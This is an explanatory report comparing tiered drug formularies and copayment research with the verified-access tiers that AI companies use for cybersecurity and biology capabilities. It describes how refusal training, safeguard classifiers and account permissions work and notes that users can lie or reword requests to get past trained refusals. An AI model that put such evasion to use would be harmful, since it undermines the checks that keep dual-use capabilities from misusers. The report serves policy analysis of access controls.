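# Tiered drug formularies as a model for tiered access to frontier AI capabilities

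## What a tiered formulary is, and what AI companies restrict

A tiered formulary is a health plan's list of covered drugs, divided into tiers that determine how much the patient pays. Most American drug plans use one to steer patients toward cheaper medicines while still covering expensive ones. AI companies have recently begun to offer different levels of access to their models. Verified users, whose identity and sometimes work the company has checked, get more capabilities than the general public, mainly in cybersecurity and biology.

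This report tests an analogy between tiered formularies and tiered access to AI. The analogy is not a proposal from any company or regulator. It is worth testing because drug plans have decades of experience with graded hurdles, and because they built those hurdles to hold down expense rather than to prevent misuse, which is the AI companies' aim. Misuse here means deliberately using a capability to cause harm or for a forbidden purpose. The central question is therefore whether a graded cost or hurdle deters the people its designers had in mind or other people who happen to find it harder to clear.

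### Who pays for a prescription

Employers are the main source of health insurance for working-age Americans. The *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026), an annual survey by the health-policy research organisation KFF, estimates that almost 157 million people under 65 have such coverage. About seven in ten covered workers are in self-funded plans, in which the employer pays the medical bills itself instead of buying insurance. Medicare, the federal programme for older people and some people with disabilities, offers drug coverage through private plans. *Medicare Part D Enrollment, Premiums, and Cost Sharing in 2026* (Cubanski and Damico, 2026) reports that these plans had 56 million enrollees that year.

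Patients also pay a premium and often a yearly deductible, which they must spend before the plan starts to pay. They usually owe part of the price of each prescription as well. This part is called cost-sharing, and it can be a copayment (a fixed sum, such as $12) or coinsurance (a percentage of the price).

The standard argument for cost-sharing is moral hazard, the tendency of people to use more of a service when insurance pays most of its price. Goff (2002), in *Pharmacy Benefits*, a briefing for federal health policymakers, reported that American consumers paid 48 percent of the country's drug costs out of pocket in 1990 and 28 percent in 1998, while the share paid by private insurance rose from 34 to 51 percent. Goff attributed part of this shift to flat copayments, which are easy to understand and administer but don't rise with the price of the drug.

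Insurers and employers usually hire a pharmacy benefit manager, or PBM, to run the drug benefit. The PBM negotiates with drug manufacturers, processes claims, pays pharmacies and draws up the formulary along with its charges and rules. In the basic trade, as Brookings' *A brief look at current debates about pharmacy benefit managers* describes it, a manufacturer accepts less than its list price in exchange for a place on the formulary. Much of the discount comes as a rebate, which the manufacturer pays after the sale. KFF's *What to Know About Pharmacy Benefit Managers (PBMs) and Federal Efforts* (2025) cites a Federal Trade Commission figure that three firms handled 79 percent of prescription claims in 2023.

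### Generic, preferred, non-preferred

A company sells a brand-name drug under a protected name, normally while it holds the patent. When the patent runs out, other manufacturers can sell generic versions. Medicare's *How do drug plans work?* defines a generic as a copy that matches the original in dosage form, strength, safety, quality and intended use. The generic's maker must prove to the Food and Drug Administration that it works the same way as the original.

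The line between preferred and non-preferred brands is less clear. KFF gives a brand with no generic substitute as its example of a preferred drug, and a brand that has one as its example of a non-preferred drug. Manufacturer discounts and rebates also affect a brand's tier. According to *Physician and Patient Adjustment to Reference Pricing for Drugs*, PBMs typically put generics in the first tier, brands with substantial rebates in the second, and brands with little or no rebate in the third. *Three-tier formularies increase cost sharing for retirees in generous plans* likewise describes second-tier drugs as those on which plans generally get discounts or rebates.

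The label "non-preferred" mostly reflects price and bargaining, and does not mean that the drug is dangerous or even medically worse. A higher tier in a drug plan usually means a more expensive product, though a reader who comes from AI safety could easily assume it means a more hazardous one.

Sources use the word "formulary" differently. In the earliest three-tier plans, the third tier held "nonformulary" brands, and KFF still defines non-preferred drugs as those not on the formulary or preferred list. Medicare uses "formulary" for the whole list of covered drugs, including non-preferred ones, and the rest of this report does the same.

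### From two tiers to five

Three-tier copayments appeared in the late 1990s. Before that, a typical plan charged one copayment for generics and a somewhat higher one for brands, or the same for everything. Employers wanted a stronger measure because their drug spending was growing by 17 or 18 percent a year around 2000, as Goff reported. They also worried about companies advertising prescription drugs directly to the public. Federal regulators had relaxed the rules on this advertising in 1997, and industry spending on it rose from $55 million in 1991 to more than $2.5 billion in 2001. Charging more for an advertised brand was one way to counter the advertising without refusing to cover the drug.

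The share of covered workers in three-tier plans rose quickly, from 27 percent in 2000 to 63 percent in 2003, according to KFF's *Employer Health Benefits* (2013). Some plans then added a fourth tier for "lifestyle" drugs, and others added one for costly biologics (medicines made from living sources). The share of workers in plans with four or more tiers rose from 14 percent in 2012 to 23 percent in 2013. In 2026, 82 percent of covered workers are in plans with at least three tiers, not counting tiers reserved for specialty drugs, and only 6 percent pay the same for every drug.

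These are KFF's average copayments for workers in plans with three or more tiers, in the dollars of each year:

| Tier | Usual contents | 2000 | 2013 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generics | $8 | $10 | $12 |
| 2 | Preferred brands | $15 | $29 | $36 |
| 3 | Non-preferred brands | $29 | $52 | $66 |
| 4 | Lifestyle, specialty or other high-cost drugs | not surveyed | $80 | $136 |

The survey's methods have changed over the years, so the columns are only roughly comparable, but they clearly show that plans have put nearly all of the added charge on the drugs they would like patients to avoid. Over 26 years, the charge for a generic rose by $4 and the charge for a non-preferred brand rose by $37, which widened the gap between them from $21 to $54.

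Many plans now have a separate tier for specialty drugs, which are expensive medicines for complex conditions such as cancer or multiple sclerosis. Among workers at firms with 200 or more employees whose plans cover these drugs, 62 percent have at least one such tier. Coinsurance is more common than a copayment in these tiers and averages 27 percent of the drug's price.

Medicare drug plans usually have five tiers: preferred generics, other generics, preferred brands, non-preferred drugs and specialty drugs. Most of the large national stand-alone plans charge nothing for preferred generics. For higher tiers, plans now mostly charge coinsurance, a percentage of the drug's price, instead of a fixed sum. Cubanski and Damico found that 97 percent of enrollees in stand-alone plans pay coinsurance for preferred brands, and all of them pay it for non-preferred drugs, at a median rate of 34 percent.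 A yearly cap limits enrollees' out-of-pocket spending to $2,100.

One early variant comes closer than an ordinary formulary to what AI companies are attempting. Around 2002 the telephone company Verizon gave some of its employees a plan with what Goff called a "rules-driven" third tier. A cholesterol drug on the formulary cost the patient $35 if the doctor prescribed it to prevent a first bout of heart disease, but $15 if the patient already had heart disease or diabetes and the doctor judged it the most suitable choice. Verizon's tier thus depended on who was taking the drug and why, whereas an ordinary formulary assigns the tier by drug and charges every member of the plan the same amount. Some experts thought this was state-of-the-art design, while others called it meddling. Patients had trouble working out in advance what their plan would cover.

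### One patient, two drugs

A doctor could treat a patient's high cholesterol with a generic in tier 1 or a brand-name drug in tier 3. If the patient's plan charges the 2026 averages and they fill the prescription once a month, the generic costs them $144 a year and the brand-name drug $792.

Suppose the generic has a price of $20 a month and the brand $300 (invented figures). The plan then pays $8 a month for the generic and $234 for the brand. The brand's price is $280 higher, but the patient pays only $54 more and the plan pays the other $226. If the manufacturer raises the brand's price to $400, the patient still pays $66 and the plan pays the whole increase. With coinsurance at KFF's third-tier average of 35 percent, the patient would have paid $105 before the increase and $140 after it. Plans have moved to percentages on the upper tiers mainly because the patient's payment then rises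 with the price.

If the brand contains the same active ingredient as the generic, the patient should probably take the generic and save $648 a year. If the brand is a different drug for the same condition, the answer depends on the patient. Someone who asked for the brand after seeing a commercial can switch at little loss. Someone who has already tried the generic and had bad side effects cannot, and owes the same $66. The copayment separates patients only by whether they will pay $54 more, which depends on income as well as medical need. There was an early hint that tiers did not work only by changing behaviour. When the PBM Express Scripts studied a move from two tiers to three, 10 of the 17 percentage points of savings came from patients paying more.

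### Hurdles other than price

Plans also attach conditions to certain drugs, separate from the copayment. Medicare (2022) says these are meant to ensure that patients use the drugs correctly and only when medically necessary.

- Prior authorization means that the plan must approve a drug for a particular patient before it will pay.
- Step therapy means that the patient must first try a preferred drug and show that it did not serve.
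- A quantity limit caps how much of a drug the plan will pay for at a time.
- Exclusion means that the plan does not cover the drug at all. The Kaiser Family Foundation, as KFF was formerly known, listed it alongside quantity limits as a "direct" limit on use.

These are all forms of friction, meaning the money, time, paperwork or proof of identity required to obtain something. A copayment requires money from the patient. Prior authorization requires time and paperwork, much of it from the doctor's office.

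Every item on the list, including exclusion, governs payment. A patient whose plan won't cover a drug can still buy it at full price with a valid prescription. A separate system, the law on prescriptions and controlled substances, determines who may possess a drug.

### What an AI provider restricts

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text and other data to set its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Today's models answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks using other programs. Usually the model runs on computers that the provider controls, and users send it requests over the internet. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download their parameters and run the model without the developer's control.

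Providers restrict some abilities because those abilities are dual-use, meaning that people can use them both to protect and to harm. Finding flaws in software is the clearest case. A security engineer searches a program for a mistake that would let an outsider in so that the company can repair it, while a criminal searches for the same mistake to get in. Their work is nearly identical until the last step. Sometimes even that step is the same, because companies hire testers to break into their own systems, and a tester may need a working attack to prove that a flaw is real.

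In biology, too, advice on growing a virus in the laboratory, or on how a mutation changes its behaviour, can help either a vaccine researcher or someone trying to make a more dangerous pathogen. A company can often patch a software flaw once it knows about it, but there is no comparable fix for a released pathogen. A provider might therefore reasonably accept more risk of error in cybersecurity than in biology.

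The provider can apply restrictions in several places, including the model itself. During training, the developer can reward the model for refusing certain kinds of request, which adjusts its parameters so that it becomes likely to decline them. This tendency remains wherever the model is deployed. However, the model has little to judge by except the conversation, and a user can lie about their purpose or word the request to get past the training.

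A safeguard classifier is a separate automated system that screens requests, and often the model's answers too, and blocks those it rates as risky. It typically gives each exchange a score, and the provider chooses the score above which the exchange is blocked. A stricter setting stops more misuse but also blocks more security engineers and biologists who are doing their jobs. The provider can change the setting without retraining the model, and can use different settings for different customers.

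Account permissions make tiers possible. Before a request reaches the model, the provider's computers can look up the account it came from and decide which model that account may use and which classifiers apply. Unlike training and classifiers, which mostly deal with what someone is asking, permissions depend on who is asking, so they are only as reliable as the provider's knowledge of that person. Providers often combine all of these methods, for instance by relaxing a cybersecurity classifier for verified security firms while leaving the biology classifier on.

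This arrangement differs from a drug plan in two important ways. First, the AI tier is assigned to the user, or to the user and the purpose together, so it resembles Verizon's unusual third tier more than the standard three. Second, the provider controls supply as well as payment, so a user it turns down cannot get the capability from that provider by paying full price, although they may find another provider or an open-weight model that meets their needs.

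A copayment succeeds if it moves enough patients to generics to save the plan money, and the few who insist on the expensive brand do the plan little harm. With a dangerous AI capability, the few who persist may cause all of the harm. An AI provider therefore needs to know not only how many people a hurdle turns away but also its selection, which is how much more strongly it deters misusers than legitimate users. An identity check that stops half of all misusers and one in twenty legitimate users has strong selection, while a fee that stops one in twenty of each has none, even though it reduces total use.

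## What copayments do to the use of medicines

Researchers know more about copayments than about any other barrier in a drug plan. Insurers receive a claim for every filled prescription, so researchers can compare what the same patients took before and after a price change. In one famous experiment, they assigned the prices at random.

### Why a copayment should cut waste

Suppose a drug costs $100 a month. A patient without insurance buys it only if it is worth at least $100 a month to them. If insurance lowers the patient's price to $10, someone who gets $40 of benefit will take it too, and $60 of the money spent on it each month is wasted. Other members pay for this through their premiums. This overuse is called moral hazard, and it doesn't require dishonesty. If the plan raises the copayment to $50, this patient stops taking the drug, while someone for whom it is worth $400 pays the extra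 and keeps taking it.

By this argument, the patients who stop taking a drug when its price rises should be those for whom it was barely worth the old price. If patients judge their own benefit correctly, a copayment is therefore an excellent way to separate valuable use from wasteful use, and nobody has to examine the patients to apply it.

Economists measure how strongly use responds to price with the price elasticity, the percentage change in use divided by the percentage change in price. If a plan raises a copayment from $10 to $15 and its members fill 90 prescriptions instead of the previous 100, use has fallen 10 percent after a 50 percent price increase, and the elasticity is −0.2.

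That is close to the elasticity in the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which *The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006) summarises. Between 1971 and 1982, the research institute RAND enrolled more than 7,700 people under 65 and randomly assigned their families to insurance plans. Some families got free care, while others paid 25, 50 or 95 percent of their medical bills, up to a yearly cap that depended on income. Those who paid 25 percent spent 20 percent less on care than the free group, and those who paid 95 percent spent about 30 percent less.

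A price rise from zero can't be expressed as a percentage of the starting price, so economists divide each change by the midpoint between the old and new values. A fall in spending from 100 to 70 is 35 percent of the midpoint, and a price rise from 0 to 95 is 200 percent, so the elasticity is about −0.18. Most of the drop in spending came from people who never went to the doctor. Once people had started treatment, cost-sharing had only a modest effect on its cost.

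Economists could use an elasticity of this size to estimate the waste in dollars. Baicker, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2012), in *Behavioral Hazard in Health Insurance*, give the standard result: moving people from the 95 percent plan to free care wasted $291 per person, in 1984 dollars. This calculation assumes that the care people gave up was worth less than it cost, without using any information about their health.

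### Switching and stopping

A member whose brand-name drug is placed in tier 3 can switch to a cheaper alternative in a lower tier, as the tiers are meant to encourage, or stop treatment. Either choice reduces the plan's spending. A wider gap between tiers gives members a reason to switch. But if the plan raises the charge on every tier, switching offsets only part of the increase.

Huskamp, Deverka and Epstein (2003), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, studied two employers that changed their formularies in different ways. Employer A moved from one tier to three in 2000 and raised all its copayments at once. Employer B already had two tiers and added a third, changing only the charge for tier-3 drugs. Because patients often switch or stop medicines for reasons unrelated to copayments, the researchers also followed a comparison group for each employer, covered by the same insurer.

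They looked at statins (which lower cholesterol), ACE inhibitors (which lower blood pressure) and proton pump inhibitors (which reduce stomach acid). These are the results for patients who had been taking a tier-3 drug, as the Harvard Gazette's *When costs shift from insurers to employees, some patients stop taking medication* (2003) gives them, with the comparison group in parentheses:

| Drug class | Employer A: switched to a lower tier | Employer A: stopped | Employer B: switched to a lower tier |
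|---|---|---|---|
| Statins | 49% (17%) | 21% (11%) | 48% (8%) |
| ACE inhibitors | 42% (4%) | 16% (6%) | 41% (15%) |
| Proton pump inhibitors | 35% (1%) | 32% (19%) | 18% (2%) |

Among patients taking tier-3 statins at Employer A, the share who switched to a cheaper statin was 32 percentage points higher than in the comparison group, and the share who stopped taking statins was 10 points higher. So for every three additional patients who switched, about one more stopped. Employer B had at least as much additional switching among statin users, with no marked increase in stopping.

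The most likely explanation is that the price gap between tiers led patients to switch drugs, while the overall price increase led some to stop treatment. Patients at Employer A ended up paying more than twice as much for these drugs as the comparison group. But the study covered only two employers, and Employer A changed its tiers and its overall prices at the same time, so the study can't fully separate the two effects.

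Retirees reacted less strongly to higher copayments. Huskamp, Deverka and Landrum (2007) compared four retiree plans that adopted a third tier with two that didn't, and found little effect on whether patients continued their medicines, although a small minority became more likely to interrupt or stop treatment. The increases were moderate, with one plan going from copayments of $5 and $10 to $5, $15 and $30. *Three-tier formularies increase cost sharing for retirees in generous plans* reports that in one plan 47 percent of patients taking tier-3 statins moved to a lower tier, compared with 27 percent in the comparison plans.

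Fewer than half of tier-3 users switched, and the rest paid more. For ACE inhibitors, one plan's monthly spending fell by $7.72 while its members' spending rose by $6.28. About four-fifths of the plan's saving therefore came from shifting costs to patients, an even larger share than in the Express Scripts study.

Insurers can also save without patients changing their behaviour. *Insurers save with incentive-based formularies, but consumers pay more out of pocket* describes an insurer with 1.25 million members whose drug spending fell by about 20 percent when it moved to three tiers. Huskamp, Frank and McGuigan (2005) concluded that a third tier gives the payer bargaining power over manufacturers, and that some of the savings probably come from larger rebates.

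From 2006, Medicare's standard drug benefit had a coverage gap, nicknamed the donut hole. Once a patient's drugs had cost about $2,500 in a year, the patient paid the full price until spending reached a much higher threshold. *Changes in Drug Utilization during a Gap in Insurance Coverage* reports that people exposed to these prices stopped at least one drug at 1.72 times the rate of those who were not. They were also 40 percent less likely to switch drugs. This is surprising, because patients save far more by choosing a generic when they pay full price than when they pay a copayment. Some may have been waiting for their coverage to start again in January.

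### Which medicines people give up

Stopping would do little harm if patients gave up only the drugs they didn't need. The RAND researchers checked whether they did by grouping medical conditions according to how well doctors could treat them. Among adults with free care, 28 percent sought help at least once a year for acute conditions with highly effective treatments, compared with 19 percent of those who shared the cost. For conditions that treatment rarely helps, the figures were 11 and 7 percent, so both kinds of care fell by about a third. Care for chronic conditions with highly effective treatments fell less, from 13 to 11 percent. For prescription drugs, the cuts to more and less effective treatment were roughly equal, and Brook and colleagues call cost-sharing potentially "a blunt tool".

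Much of the care that participants went without must have done them little good, because the average participant's health did not suffer. The poorest and sickest 6 percent, however, did better with free care on 4 of the 30 conditions measured, and the improvement in blood pressure implied about 10 percent fewer deaths among people with hypertension. The experiment also excluded older people and capped what families had to pay, so it left out many of the people and prices for which harm was most likely.

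In *The Health Costs of Cost-Sharing*, Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer (2021) studied older people who could face the full price of their medicines in Medicare's coverage gap. Most people join a Medicare drug plan in the month they turn 65. In their first year they all got the same allowance before the gap, so those who joined later had more to spend each month. In 2008 someone who joined in February had the equivalent of $228 a month, while someone who joined in September had $628. Birth month is close to random, so comparing these people is almost like running an experiment.

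The researchers had data on 358,706 new enrollees from 2007 to 2012 and focused on the 96,849 whose early spending put them at risk of reaching the gap. In this group, 35 percent of those who enrolled in February had reached the gap by the end of the year, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those who enrolled in September. Each $100 reduction in the monthly allowance, a cut of about a quarter, raised the December death rate by 0.0164 percentage points, or 13.9 percent, which is about one more death that month for every 6,100 people.

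Several checks support the result. The researchers found no effect among people who spent too little to approach the gap, and no significant effect in 2011–2012, after Medicare had begun to close it. They also repeated the analysis in 541 settings where the month people joined made no such difference to drug prices, and the main estimate was larger than 527 of the results. Given its standard error, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about double the estimate. The 13.9 percent figure comes from the version Chandra and colleagues published in 2024. The first version (2021) reported a 32.7 percent rise in deaths, but for a different change, a price increase of about a third.

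Patients at the highest risk of a heart attack or stroke cut back on their heart drugs about four times as much as lower-risk patients. This is harder to reconcile with the standard theory, which predicts that they would cut back least. Cutbacks were similar in richer and poorer neighbourhoods, so lack of money is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Stopping some drugs suddenly can also be worse than never having taken them. Chandra and colleagues cite a 1975 trial that alternated a blood-pressure drug with a placebo in 20 heart patients. Ten patients had adverse cardiac events, all while on the placebo, and six of the events were heart attacks or deaths.

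A sudden jump to full price for every drug is much harsher than a $30 step between tiers. The mortality estimate is therefore better evidence of how badly patients can choose when prices rise than of how many deaths an ordinary formulary causes.

### Behavioral hazard

Baicker and colleagues call this kind of mistake behavioral hazard: people misuse care, against their own interest, because of errors or psychological biases. A patient with high blood pressure may feel well, and the copayment is due today, while the stroke the drug might prevent is years away and may never happen. People also forget their pills or wrongly believe that the pills don't work. When Chandra and colleagues surveyed 200 patients, only a third thought that missing their drugs for up to a month could have serious consequences.

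In the standard model, a patient takes a drug if its benefit, *b*, is greater than its price, *p*. With behavioral hazard, the patient also makes an error, *e*, and takes the drug if *b* + *e* > *p*. Suppose the $100 drug is worth $400 to a patient who feels fine and thinks it is worth only $25. The error is −$375, so the patient fills the prescription at a $10 copayment but stops at $50. The plan and the patient save $100 between them, but the patient loses $400 worth of health. This patient's insurance claims look the same as those of the patient who was getting $40 of benefit and stopped at the same price, so the elasticity alone can't show whether a copayment has prevented waste or caused harm.

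An economist could answer that patients may have sensible reasons for stopping a medicine that researchers don't know about, such as muscle pain from a statin. Baicker and colleagues accept that this explains some cases but doubt that it explains most. They cite an estimate that a $10 increase in copayments reduced the use of cholesterol drugs by similar amounts among high-risk and lower-risk patients. Text-message reminders also get people to take more of their medicine without changing its side effects or price, which is hard to explain if the patients had weighed everything up and decided to stop.

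Behavioral hazard can also lead to overuse, as when parents seek antibiotics for ear infections, which the drugs often don't help. But underuse is the greater problem for copayments, because a higher price makes underuse worse.

### Charging less for drugs that work

If patients undervalue some drugs, a plan can charge them less for those drugs, an approach called value-based insurance design. It sets the copayment by how much good a drug does, rather than mainly by what the drug costs the plan, as an ordinary formulary does. In Baicker and colleagues' model, the best copayment for a very effective drug can be zero if patients are sensitive to its price, or even negative, which means paying people to take it. The idea also helped shape the 2010 Affordable Care Act rule that made many preventive services free, according to AJMC's *The Impact of Cost Sharing on High Value Care*.

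The results have been mixed. One trial gave heart-attack patients their preventive drugs for free. *Opportunities for improving use of evidence‐based therapy* reports that adherence (taking the medicine as prescribed) rose by about 5 percentage points and strokes fell by 31 percent, but that the trial's main outcome, which combined vascular events with procedures to reopen blocked arteries, did not change significantly. Baicker and colleagues used this trial to compare the two theories. The standard formula implied that free drugs had caused a modest loss, but allowing for behavioral hazard gave a gain ten times as large. Their calculation relies on a fall in major vascular events, so it is less certain than the rise in adherence.

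A Canadian trial that removed copayments on preventive drugs for 4,761 low-income people aged 65 and over at high risk of heart disease had more disappointing results. AJMC's *Making Preventive Drugs Free Doesn't Change Health Outcomes, Study Finds* reports that they saved an average of CA$35 a month for three years, with little effect on their health. The American College of Cardiology's *Eliminating Copays for Preventive Drugs Does Not Reduce Cardiac Events* (2023) reports no reduction in cardiac events. A modest, steady copayment is very different from suddenly having to pay full price, so the trial doesn't necessarily contradict the Medicare mortality study. Free drugs also can't do much for people who stop taking them for reasons other than cost. DAIC (2023), a cardiology trade publication, cites estimates that about one in eight people with these conditions give cost as a primary reason.

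More recent evidence is similar. *The cost-effectiveness of value-based insurance design initiatives in managing cardiometabolic diseases* (Jana-Valencia, Castro and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 studies and found that lower copayments generally improve adherence modestly, but don't reliably improve health or reduce total spending. The American College of Cardiology's *Medicare Reforms Linked to Fewer Seniors Skipping Heart Medications* (2026) reports that researchers estimated about 70,000 fewer low-income seniors skipped or delayed doses after Medicare's 2024 drug-cost reforms, although one of their analyses found no significant difference.

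Under a value-based plan, someone still has to decide which drugs are valuable, and often for which patients. Patients were supposed to make that medical judgement themselves when they faced a copayment.

### Price as a filter

Copayments clearly reduce average use, and a well-chosen difference in copayment between tiers moves many patients to cheaper drugs. There is much less evidence that the prescriptions copayments eliminate are the low-value ones. Graf, Baumgardner and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Evidence on Cost Sharing and Alternative Insurance Designs*, reviewed 31 studies and found little support for the claim that broad cost-sharing makes the use of care more efficient. A drug company employee and a researcher from a centre for value-based design were among the authors, and both had reasons to welcome that conclusion, but the RAND results point in the same direction.

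Copayments sometimes reduce the use of nonessential drugs somewhat more than the use of essential ones. *A systematic umbrella review of the association of prescription drug insurance* cites a study of elderly patients in which cost-sharing reduced the use of essential drugs by 9 percent and nonessential drugs by 15 percent. But most of the prescriptions lost can still be essential if essential drugs make up most prescriptions to begin with. If 80 of every 100 prescriptions were for essential drugs (an invented figure), these reductions would eliminate about seven essential prescriptions and three nonessential ones.

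## How applications, first steps and limits work in drug plans and AI programmes

A copayment leaves the decision to patients, who have to guess how much a drug will help them. A drug plan can make more of the decision itself by requiring an application, making patients try a cheaper drug first, capping the amount it covers or refusing to pay at all. AI companies hardly use price to restrict dangerous capabilities, but they have a version of each of these other tools.

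### Prior authorization

When a drug needs prior authorization, the plan rejects the pharmacy's claim until it has approved the drug for that patient. The doctor's office reports the diagnosis, the patient's past treatments and sometimes test results, and the plan compares these with its written criteria. Medicare gives its drug plans 72 hours to decide, or 24 hours if waiting could seriously harm the patient. An approval usually covers one drug for a fixed period, often a year.

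The best evidence on how prior authorization affects drug use comes from *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot-Goldberg, Burn, Layton and Vabson, 2023). Medicare subsidises drug coverage for people on low incomes and randomly assigns many of those who don't choose a plan to a default one. The default plans differ in which drugs need authorization, so the study could compare similar people who did and didn't face paperwork for a particular drug. People with this subsidy pay very little for any drug, so copayments can't explain much of the difference in use.

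A restriction reduced use of the drug by 26.8 percent. About half of those deterred took a related drug instead, and the other half took nothing. Huskamp and colleagues found a better ratio for statins at Employer A, where about three additional patients switched for each one who stopped, although the drugs and patients were different.

The restrictions saved $96 per person per year, or 3.6 percent of drug spending, more than nine times the roughly $10 they cost in paperwork. It is less clear whether patients were better off. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues infer from people's choices that the savings probably exceeded what patients would have paid for the drugs they gave up. That inference is weaker if patients undervalue their medicines, as research on behavioral hazard suggests they do. Someone who doesn't follow up on a form for a blood-pressure drug may be making the same mistake as someone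 who stops taking it over a $50 copayment.

A plan that requires an application can reduce a drug's use even if it turns few people down, because some doctors will prescribe something else as soon as they see that a form is needed. The application therefore filters people by the effort it takes as well as by the plan's decision, and only the decision uses information about the patient.

### Applying to OpenAI

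OpenAI has a programme for security professionals called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access in May. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with looser classifiers, so that it would help them analyse malware or check that a patch works. A few defenders of critical infrastructure got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to be more permissive for work such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a company's systems) and red teaming (in which a team plays the part of an attacker).

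One of OpenAI's examples shows how the levels differ. A user asks for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a published vulnerability in widely used web software. The public model refuses and offers to write a scanner that checks for the flaw, while the model for verified defenders writes the exploit. When the user then asks to run it against a live web address, the model for verified defenders also refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool to do this and tries it on a local test system.

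OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company reorganised this in August into two tiers above public access. Daybreak Blue gives approved users GPT-5.6 Sol, then a leading general-purpose model, without the separate system that screens cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specially for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders had faced high refusal rates from all the leading companies' models.

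The Blue and Red tiers are both open to individuals and organisations whose work is authorised. OpenAI checks applicants' identity, requires them to attest to how they will use the model and monitors what they do. Individuals, enterprises and governments apply for Blue through separate routes, and an administrator must submit an enterprise's application, according to OpenAI's help pages. Red requires a separate approval, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*.

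OpenAI has kept this structure as its models have improved. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not give everyone equal access to all of Astra's cyber capabilities. On 5 November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained this model to find and test exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that the model is going first to a small number of approved customers.

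### Applying to Anthropic

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it judged its model Claude Mythos Preview better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and decided not to release it generally. Instead, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries (*Claude Mythos 5.2*). For the next expansion, it gave priority to essential infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers (*Expanding Project Glasswing*).

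Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on its less powerful models for vetted professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced on 6 October that the programme would have three tiers and include Mythos models. Glasswing members are moving to the highest tier, Specialized Access. The public models block most cybersecurity work.

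Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives these conditions:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that a reported flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
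| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main evidence | Proof of identity or business registration, a description of the work | Proof of an established testing practice | Proof of authority to test such systems, and details of what Red Team Access can't do |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None set |

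The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on who is applying. A company's own red team must show that the company has an established security programme, for instance through a recognised certificate or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and demonstrate its skill through certifications, published work or a redacted test report. A security firm needs only one strong credential, such as a testing accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, at least two certified testers, public information about its services, and a client reference or similar document from the past 12 months.

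Much of this evidence takes time to build up. An applicant could invent a description of their work in an afternoon, but they couldn't quickly produce a year-old business registration. Anthropic also prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and says that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. These outside bodies fill part of the doctor's role in prior authorization, because they know something about the applicant beyond what the applicant tells them. The rules also keep out some capable people with good intentions, such as independent researchers, who can't get Red Team Access however many flaws they have found.

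Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application in depth with the US government. Red Team reviews currently take longer than two weeks because of high demand. Defense Access covers emergency work, such as a company's response to an ongoing break-in, where that delay would be a serious problem. Its two-day target is similar to Medicare's 72 hours. Since October, Anthropic has added the newer Mythos 5.2 to the programme, and on 15 December it will tighten the account-security rules for Defense Access.

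An approval under either company's programme covers much more than a prior authorization does. A drug plan approves one drug for one patient, while Anthropic approves an organisation, which can then make any number of requests of the permitted kinds without applying again. Anthropic's rules are closer to a drug plan's when the work is for someone else. By default, its programme covers only work on an organisation's own systems, and a security firm needs a separate approval for each service or product it offers to customers.

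### Applying for a biology model

OpenAI also restricts GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life sciences research. In April it offered the first model to selected business customers in the United States. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) gives three principles for access: the organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have proper oversight to prevent misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure environment. Eligible organisations in other countries have been able to apply since September.

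According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, an authorised representative verifies the organisation and describes the research and intended use. After OpenAI's reviews, an owner or administrator accepts the terms and authorises activation. A laboratory at an American university can apply through its lead researcher, but individuals cannot apply on their own, as they can in both companies' cyber programmes.

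OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind has two tiers. Discovery is for everyday scientific work, such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for what OpenAI calls frontier biological work and includes its newest biology model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of approved organisations can use. Discovery users need another review to get access to Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, which makes sense if it knows more about the organisations in the higher tier. Anthropic has a similar scheme for biologists, the Life Sciences Verification Program.

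### Step therapy

In a drug plan with step therapy, a computer does much of the checking. When the pharmacist submits a claim for the second-step drug, the plan's system searches the patient's earlier claims for the first-step drug. If it finds such a claim, it can approve payment immediately. If not, the doctor has to show that the patient has already tried the first-step drug without success or can't safely take it.

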